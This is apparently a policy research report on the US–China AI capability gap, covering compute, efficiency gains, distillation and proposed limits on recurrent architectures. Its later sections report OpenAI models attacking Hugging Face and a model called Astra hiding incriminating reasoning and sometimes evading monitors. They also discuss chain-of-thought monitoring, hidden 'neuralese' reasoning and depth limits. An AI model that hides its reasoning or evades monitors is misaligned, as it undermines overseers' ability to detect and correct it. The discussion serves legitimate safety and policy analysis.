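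In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that labs with a lot of compute also have an advantage in discovering innovations, because small experiments can miss the most valuable ones. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks that researchers can predict large-scale results from smaller ones, and replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. The larger Chinese developers can run experiments of that size too, so this gives leading labs an advantage over universities more than it gives the United States an advantage over China.

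### Gains that are neutral or shrink with scale

The NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence from many small innovations. It is a competition to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the study by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that efficiency at about this scale improved 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026, with the training data held constant. None of the winning changes was clearly scale-dependent in the way the Transformer was. They improved efficiency slightly less in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in the small one.

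The competition rewards tricks that work on small models, and its founder has said some probably would not work on larger ones. Studies of famous innovations have the opposite bias, because methods that fail at large scale rarely become famous. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

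Better data may also help smaller models more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested combinations of model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, in models trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest scale, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

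Patel and Han suspect that filtering data matters less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a large model must train on it many times. Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 with newer data fit this pattern: the smallest version needed about a tenth as much text as the original, and the largest about a third. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-2 and probably did not choose the best amount of data for each size.

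They also argue that better designs have been valuable mainly for making more compute usable. As training runs get larger, they may become unstable, run out of memory or slow down because chips spend too long exchanging data. A method that solves such a problem helps developers that have reached that scale much more than those that have not.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how estimates of efficiency can be distorted. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, and the connections between them reduce that to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. This is a 1.5x gain, but it only removes a problem that the extra chips created. A developer with fewer chips did not have the problem, so it did not need the solution. If analysts count the gain as an increase in both efficiency and compute, they overstate how much better the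 larger developer's methods are.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The most important disputed case is the mixture-of-experts design, which the leading Chinese models use. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, compares it with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The researchers trained more than 300 models and measured how many times more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss.

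Mixture-of-experts models had a larger advantage when they used a smaller share of their experts for each token. The advantage also grew with the compute budget, following a power law, so the design is scale-dependent by this measure. For a training run of 10²² operations, the researchers predicted a saving of more than 7x for a model that used 3.1% of its experts for each token.

Researchers tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms a large saving at one scale, but a single comparison cannot confirm how fast the saving grows with scale.

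Other work suggests a constant advantage. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a saving of about 2x at every scale, provided that the number of experts stays the same, though they call the evidence uncertain. In the theoretical analysis of *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), performance improves with the number of parameters in use at the same rate as in dense models, and extra experts mostly add a fixed advantage.

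The comparisons may disagree partly because they hold different things constant. If developers add experts as their budgets grow, the saving can rise even if it would stay constant for any one design. That would help developers with more compute, but the added experts would also require more memory. This is only a partial explanation, because Tian and colleagues find that the saving also grows when the share of experts in use stays the same. On current evidence, mixture-of-experts models are probably somewhat scale-dependent, but this is much less certain than it is for the Transformer.

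### How far past cases predict new ones

Only two of the innovations tested were strongly scale-dependent, and one of them corrected a mistake, so that gain cannot be repeated. Most improvements to the Transformer seem to help about equally at every scale or slightly less at larger ones. Mertens and colleagues found no clear change in the value of extra compute between 2022 and 2025, which also suggests that recent innovations have been roughly neutral. A typical new training method should therefore help both countries about equally if both can use it. A completely new architecture is more likely to favour American developers, but nobody can say how much more likely because there is only one well-studied example.

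Reinforcement learning may be another exception. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms increased the benefit of adding compute. Training a model to reason would probably have been wasteful at the size of GPT-2, but it became very valuable at the size of GPT-4. Chinese developers have also reached that scale, so reaching it no longer gives American developers an advantage.

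The compute gap between the two countries is also much smaller than the range of scales in these studies. Gundlach and colleagues compare efficiency gains at scales that differ by a factor of up to ten million, whereas the compute of leading American and Chinese developers differs by a factor of about ten. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than the largest run in their extrapolation. An innovation that is useless to a university lab could therefore help Chinese developers almost as much as American ones.

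Developers may not know in advance which type of innovation they have, because small experiments can overstate or understate how much an innovation helps at large scale. A government that wanted to restrict a new design before anyone had trained it at scale would have to guess which country would lose more.

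## Why Chinese models trail by months despite a much larger compute gap

The formula for capability implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about 11 months. Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Errors in the formula's assumptions may explain part of the difference. A follower can also save compute in ways a leader can't, by copying methods that others have shown to work and by training on the outputs of better models.

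### Estimates of the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the longest record of the gap. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four months on average, and most of these open-weight models were Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

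The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an unknown capability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

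p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the method estimates difficulty separately from capability, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to that model, which Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released in June. GLM-5.2's overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was six months behind.

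Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap when it came out on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days by then and GPT-5.6 Sol for only seven, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

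Broader comparisons put K3 a few months behind. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimated the gap at three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, down from a debated six to nine. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP, lists scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, a lag of about four months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in long coding sessions.

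*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. The nine-month figure is a forecast and was not measured from released models.

### Why benchmarks can understate the lag

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which are harder for developers to tune models to. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, they scored 74% and 81%.

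GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench in CAISI's testing, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Some public tests have also become too easy to distinguish between the best models. V4-Pro solved 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them.

A model can also be close to the leaders in one field and far behind in another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. The institutes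 called these results preliminary, partly because they could run only a few tests on K3.

Release dates can also hide part of the lag. A participant in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* argued that Anthropic already had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If so, comparing release dates understates how far Moonshot trails Anthropic's internal models.

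CAISI's estimates are the best guide to general capability, though they depend on how CAISI weights different fields. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity.

### The efficiency advantage implied by the lag

If the compute gap is tenfold and effective compute grows 12x a year, as assumed earlier, each estimate of the lag implies a specific efficiency advantage for Chinese developers.

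| Estimate | Lag | Implied gap in effective compute | Chinese efficiency advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, from index scores | 4 months | 2.3x | 4.4x |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 6 months | 3.5x | 2.9x |
| Average for 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 4.3x | 2.3x |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (CAISI) | 8 months | 5.2x | 1.9x |
| Forecast from November (Ahmed) | 9 months | 6.4x | 1.6x |

The advantage needed is smaller if the compute gap is smaller. With a sevenfold gap, a seven-month lag requires an advantage of only 1.6x.

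Individual models suggest an advantage of similar size. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5, released the previous August. Ordinary efficiency growth of 3x a year would make up a factor of 1.7 between the two releases, leaving K2.5 with about a seventh of GPT-5's effective compute. But it scored 1.8 points lower, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4x in effective compute. Some other advantage, worth roughly a factor of five, must explain the rest.

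That factor is very uncertain, because the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative and American developers also differ in how well their models perform for the compute used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly eight times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower.

### Copying and hiring

Leading developers have to run the experiments that fail. A follower that knows an idea has worked can skip many of them, even if the leader has not explained its method. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first runner did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI's estimate of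 R1's training compute is about a tenth of its rough guess for o1's.

Still, a follower has to work out the missing details and then train a new model, while the leader keeps advancing. The large share of compute that MiniMax and Z.ai spend on experiments suggests that copying has not replaced much of their research. American companies copy too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can offset a tenfold compute gap.

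Hiring probably favours the leading American labs. Researchers carry ideas in both directions when they change jobs, but OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Chinese developers can also buy some of their training data. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were helping to supply this data. Purchases include practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

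### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models usually reveal few of these probabilities, so Chinese developers mostly have to train on the text the models produce.

A teacher model's written solution to a mathematics problem may show which method to try, how to check an intermediate result and when to start again. A student model trained on thousands of such solutions becomes more likely to work in the same way on new problems. Without a teacher, a developer could use reinforcement learning to find good solutions, but the model would first have to generate many failed attempts, each using compute.

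*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes several projects of this kind, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them. They trained Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller models on them.

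A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be reused. A Chinese developer pays once for an American model's answer and can use it to train any number of models. The American company has already paid for the compute that made its model capable.

### How much distillation helps

In one published example of distillation, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and those models on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

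| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, but R1 has 671 billion in total. Ordinary Qwen models would need several times as much pre-training compute as the students to match their scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. The students, particularly the smaller ones, did much worse than R1 on science questions, which suggests that a small model can learn a way of solving problems more easily than a large store of knowledge.

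Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter student model on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. The compute used for R1 was about five thousand times greater, although Alibaba had already used far more compute to pre-train the student than the distillation required.

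Distillation seems to save less compute across a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the techniques behind that gain. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI also distilled its "mini" models from models several times larger. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini scores 4.4 points lower on Epoch AI's index, which equals about four months of progress.

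Epoch AI estimates, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. The formula gives a six-month lag for a 3x gain, which is close to the measured lag, but this doesn't show that distillation is the cause, because any other 3x advantage would have the same effect.

Distillation also has limits that don't apply to adding compute. A student model rarely surpasses its teacher in the skills it copies, and it may do well on familiar benchmarks but poorly on questions that require broad knowledge. A Chinese lab still needs reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of tasks. The leading lab can refuse to sell access to its best model.

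### Accusations against Chinese labs

American companies accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models on a large scale and in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones. In disclosures in February and June 2026, Anthropic attributed exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies. SCSP lists at least 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic alleged that the companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

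These figures are Anthropic's own, and the number of exchanges does not show how much a lab learned from them. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced little more than a billion tokens, less than a third of the number needed to distil R1. Even if the allegations are true, these exchanges would therefore explain much less of DeepSeek's progress than they might of Alibaba's or MiniMax's.

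The US government took up the issue after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built models on "theft". The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's outputs only late in K3's training.

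Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, pointing to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American official said Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met their American counterparts in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

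Good evidence supports the second view. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions against labs that commit fraud, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and credits Moonshot with its own work on groups of cooperating agents. He also notes that American labs distil their own models and Chinese ones. The House committee concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Benchmark scores cannot establish that share, as SCSP acknowledges, because they measure a model's performance and not how its developer trained it.

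### The crackdown on distillation

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on the American companies' safeguards. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same source said the new US rule on overseas computing could push the release into 2027.

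If distillation gives Chinese developers a 3x gain and the safeguards remove all of it, the formula implies a loss of 5.3 months, about three times the 1.7 months they would lose if they could no longer rent chips abroad. Added to Kimi K3's lag of about four months, this would put Chinese models a little over nine months behind, similar to the November forecast. The loss would come gradually, because outputs that labs have already collected remain useful until American models are well ahead of them.

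The safeguards are unlikely to remove the whole gain. Chinese labs can reach American models through "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass on requests and hide their origin. Fedasiuk argues that nobody can enforce a complete ban, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. A Chinese lab can also learn from another Chinese lab's open-weight model, which would help it catch up with domestic rivals but would not move China's best models closer to America's.

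Z.ai has tried to match larger models with a smaller one, GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November. The model has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Longer intervals increase the average lag because a company's best model falls further behind each month until its next release. Going from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average lag if nothing else changed.

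### What would happen if American developers slowed down

Chinese developers who depend on American models would also make less progress if American developers slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be in that case. They separate capabilities that China builds with its own compute, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes.

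Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the American compute and a 3x gain from distillation, which by the formula leaves them about six months behind. If American developers then stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would catch up in about six months, but they would have no better model to distill from. To go further, they would need to reach the same effective compute without the gain from distillation, which would take until 11 months after American progress stopped. Their models would improve little between catching up and that point.

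The wait would be longer if Chinese developers also relied on American ideas. If those ideas supplied half of the growth in Chinese efficiency on a logarithmic scale, a pause in American research would slow that growth from 3x to about 1.7x a year. Chinese developers would then need about 14 months to overtake the paused American models. In this example, American developers could pause for more than twice the measured lag of six months before losing the lead.

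If American models stopped improving, the effect on Chinese developers would depend on whether they distil to save compute or because they have no good alternative. If they do it mainly to save compute, they could move compute to reinforcement learning and their own research, and overtake American models sooner. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own innovations suggest that they could do at least some of this. Their progress would still slow for a while, because they would have to run experiments whose results they now get from others.

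### Why the lag is a poor test of export controls

A short lag does not prove that the controls have failed. Judging their effect would require knowing how far Chinese developers would have trailed without them, which nobody can observe. If the controls widened the compute gap from fivefold to tenfold, they added 3.3 months to the lag in the formula. If distillation doubled Chinese efficiency over the same period, it removed 3.3 months, so the lag would be unchanged even though the controls had worked.

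Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 do not closely match the chip controls either. The United States restricted chip sales throughout this period, yet on SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart, the gap shrank from about 26 index points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek, which had adopted reasoning faster than many American companies, released R1. The later widening does not by itself show that the controls had begun to constrain Chinese developers.

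A longer lag would not prove that the controls had succeeded either. American developers might have found an efficiency gain that they kept to themselves, or progress might have slowed in both countries, which would lengthen the lag without changing the capability gap. The delay to GLM-5.5 has at least two possible causes. The source who blamed safeguards against distillation also expected the chip rule to delay the model's release further, and the release date will not show how much each contributed.

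## Who would be slowed by limits on efficient architectures

Every developer that obeyed an architecture limit would lose an efficient design, however many chips it had. People most want to limit recurrent designs, which run the same layers several times. In the best tests so far, these designs save less than a fifth of the compute needed for training. If developers in both countries gave them up, each country would probably lose a few weeks of progress, but a rule that covered only American developers would slow only those developers.

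### Why some people want to limit designs

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language. Developers can read these steps, or have another model read them, to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

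Recurrent designs let a model do more of its work without writing it down. An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its layers once and then produces the next token. A looped Transformer sends the results, which are long lists of numbers, back through some of the same layers first, which adds a limited amount of hidden calculation to each token. In latent reasoning, the model carries such numbers instead of words from one reasoning step to the next, which could hide an entire chain of thought. People call these unreadable results "neuralese".

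Some people also fear efficiency gains themselves, because limits on large data centres would not stop a learning method that needed very little hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of groups could use it to train superhuman AI. Others think this is unlikely because most of the efficiency gains that researchers have traced to particular innovations depended on large amounts of compute.

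### Leaks and confirmed facts about Astra

In early September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used looping in part of its architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Pachocki's statement does not confirm the leak because, as Raschka points out, the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes closer to confirming the leak, but OpenAI has not published the architecture. Raschka considers looping highly likely and thinks that better training methods and data explain most of Astra's performance.

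OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The overview does not mention recurrence. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the difficulty to the models' growing intelligence and ruled out architecture changes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says the cause is unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly.

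Astra's current depth may also be adjustable. In *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Rauno Arike guesses that the model loops three or four times. He quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops. This is possible in principle, since Huginn, an academic model trained with an average of 32 loops, can run with 64.

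### Defining the design by its depth

A rule against neuralese would need a definition that engineers could apply. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations a model can perform without passing the result through something people can read. Redwood Research has turned this into a more exact standard. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and the developer has not redesigned the model to treat it as another kind of data. It counts even if later training makes it hard to follow.

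For a standard Transformer, Redwood gives this approximation:

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model, context length is the number of tokens the model can take in, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Running the middle half of its layers twice raises the depth to 13,350, and running all of them twice raises it to 17,800. A thousand steps of latent reasoning would raise it to 8.9 million.

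Redwood found no open model with a readable chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A limit of 35,000 would allow the two looped versions in this example but prohibit long latent reasoning. An inspector who knew a model's architecture and planned use could check its depth before training began. Redwood proposes the measure to help companies disclose what they build, so using it as a legal limit would go beyond that proposal.

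The measure has flaws that could affect the two countries unequally. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have much more depth per layer than standard Transformers. Redwood finds K3's depth somewhat concerning, but attributes V4-Pro's to a flaw in the definition, which counts long chains of very small calculations. A tight limit based on the current definition might therefore restrict a leading Chinese model that does little extra hidden reasoning.

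Experts also disagree about how low a limit on depth would have to be. Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to plan a robust deception silently, but thinks ten or twenty times might be. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, argues that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. A limit that low could rule out ordinary models in both countries.

### Plan A in the AI 2040 scenario

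Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, co-wrote AI 2040, a scenario about how countries might slow AI development. In its "Plan A", a consortium that includes the United States and China lets companies keep improving their models but tries to get most of the improvement from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Governments can monitor large clusters of chips, but a new algorithm spreads easily because it is information. The members share all their AI research with one another and can agree to ban designs they consider unsafe.

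This openness would also give new algorithms to anyone running a secret project. Plan A therefore favours progress that is hard to copy, such as large collections of tasks for reinforcement learning, software fitted to particular chips, and algorithms that work only with a lot of compute.

Judging from how the plan works, these preferences would probably favour American developers, who have more compute and so would gain more from scale-dependent algorithms. But openness would help Chinese developers by giving them methods that American companies now keep secret, and the two effects could cancel out.

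Slower algorithmic progress would also lengthen the lag without favouring either country. If Plan A cut efficiency growth from 3x to 1.5x a year in both countries and compute kept growing 4x a year, the capability gap would stay at 2.3a, but the lag would rise from 11 months to 15.

### The argument that China would lose more

Chinese developers are short of chips, and an efficient design can substitute for the chips they cannot buy. If they have no other substitute, a ban on the design would leave them unable to make up for the shortage.

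Lennart Heim of RAND made several of these points around the start of 2025 in a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He said a company short of compute might serve one million users instead of ten million, and so have less data and less revenue to spend on chips for its next model. He also said export controls would stop working if new architectures no longer relied heavily on compute. This implies that banning such architectures would help the controls work, but Heim was discussing chips and did not propose a ban.

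A ban would take the design away from American developers too, so a shortage of chips alone does not mean China would lose more. In the formula, each country loses 0.69a by giving up a 2x gain. China loses more only if American developers can make up some of their loss, for instance by buying extra chips that Chinese developers cannot get. But if Amodei is right that efficiency gains make developers spend more, a ban might lead American developers to buy fewer chips.

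The argument is more convincing for serving users. Suppose a Chinese company has enough chips to serve one million users, but two million people want its model. A design that halves the compute per user would let the company serve them all. An American company that can already serve all ten million of its users would only save money with the same design. If the design were banned, the Chinese company could serve only half the people who want its model, while the American company would lose some profit. But if twenty million people wanted the American company's model, the ban would prevent it from serving ten million of them, compared with one million for the Chinese company.

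Looping is a poor example of such a design. As Raschka explains, a looped model needs less memory for its parameters than an ordinary model that runs the same number of layers, but it needs just as many operations and just as large a key-value cache. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that each loop normally has to wait for the previous one, which slows text generation in proportion to the number of loops. The paper also tests a version that runs the loops in parallel, which performed well with some changes.

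The efficient forms of attention that Chinese developers use fit the argument much better, because they shrink the cache. But a model with compressed attention can still write out its reasoning, so a well-written limit on neuralese would not restrict these methods.

Latent reasoning might save more if it replaced thousands of written tokens with a few hidden steps, but there is little evidence that it does. In a discussion of his earlier review, *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), Arike cites a test in which GPT-2, a small model, solved 43% of school mathematics problems when it reasoned in text and 34% when it used latent reasoning. The test did not give both methods equal compute. Raschka describes a newer design that shortened a one-billion-parameter model's written reasoning without making it less accurate, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after researchers trained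 the model to follow instructions.

### The argument that the United States would lose more

A limit on an efficient architecture would slow American developers more than Chinese developers if the architecture's gains grew with scale, if American labs adopted it first, or if the limit applied only to American labs.

The claim about scale comes from research on past innovations, especially the Transformer, and applying it to a future ban is an inference. Whether the claim holds depends on the particular design, so tests of looping are better evidence than the history of other architectures.

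If the leak is accurate, OpenAI adopted looping before other leading developers. If American labs used a 2x design for six months before Chinese labs copied it, the capability gap would be 0.69a wider during those months. A ban would remove that temporary lead, and after the six months it would reduce both countries' capabilities by the same amount.

Chinese developers do not seem far behind on looping, though. ByteDance's Ouro model runs the same 48 layers four times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. These models show that Chinese researchers know the method, but both are too small to show that a Chinese lab could train a looped model as large as Astra.

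Unreadable reasoning could also protect an American lead, because it is harder to distil, as Kahn notes. A ban would then help Chinese labs that learn from American models. The effect is probably small for now, because OpenAI has hidden most of its models' chains of thought from users since o1.

Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further with hidden reasoning, "others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He was talking about AI companies in general, but his point implies that a standard only American companies followed would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up.

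### One design with two kinds of gain

Suppose the American developer has 100 units of compute and the Chinese developer has 10. One version of a new design doubles efficiency at every scale. Another doubles it only above 50 units, a scale only the American developer can reach. The table shows the capability gap and the lag it eventually implies, assuming effective compute grows 12x a year.

| Design | No limit | Limit on both countries | Limit on the United States only |
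|---|---|---|---|
| 2x gain at every scale | 2.3a, 11 months | 2.3a, 11 months | 1.6a, 8 months |
| 2x gain above 50 units only | 3.0a, 14 months | 2.3a, 11 months | 2.3a, 11 months |

A joint limit on efficient architectures does not change the gap between the American and Chinese developers if the gain from those architectures is the same at every scale. If the gain requires 50 units of compute, the American developer loses 0.69a under the limit and the Chinese developer loses nothing.

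The American advantage in the second row would not last. A Chinese developer whose compute grew 4x a year would go from 10 units to 50 in about 14 months, or 18 months at 3x a year. Both developers could then use the design, and the results would match the first row. A scale requirement gives the United States a lasting advantage only if the gain keeps growing at higher levels of compute.

### Compute-matched tests of looping

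The reader nostalgebraist commented on Arike's 2025 review, asking how recurrent designs compare with ordinary Transformers at equal compute and how the result changes as compute grows. The reader pointed out that a developer with enough compute to run its model's layers several times could build a bigger ordinary model instead. Several studies have since tested this.

For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, looping (running the same layers more than once) uses training compute less efficiently than adding distinct layers. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compared 116 models that each ran 20 layers per token. The looped models had fewer distinct layers and repeated some of them. Running a block of layers r times was worth about r^0.46 distinct blocks, so four runs were worth about 1.9 blocks but used as much compute as four.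 A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. The disadvantage was about the same in a test with 20 times as much compute as the largest of the 116 training runs.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Truncate or Not?* after nearly 600 training runs. Models without loops made the best use of compute. Models with two loops came close and were the best of the looped models. One of them slightly outperformed an ordinary model while using 27% fewer parameters and 8% more compute.

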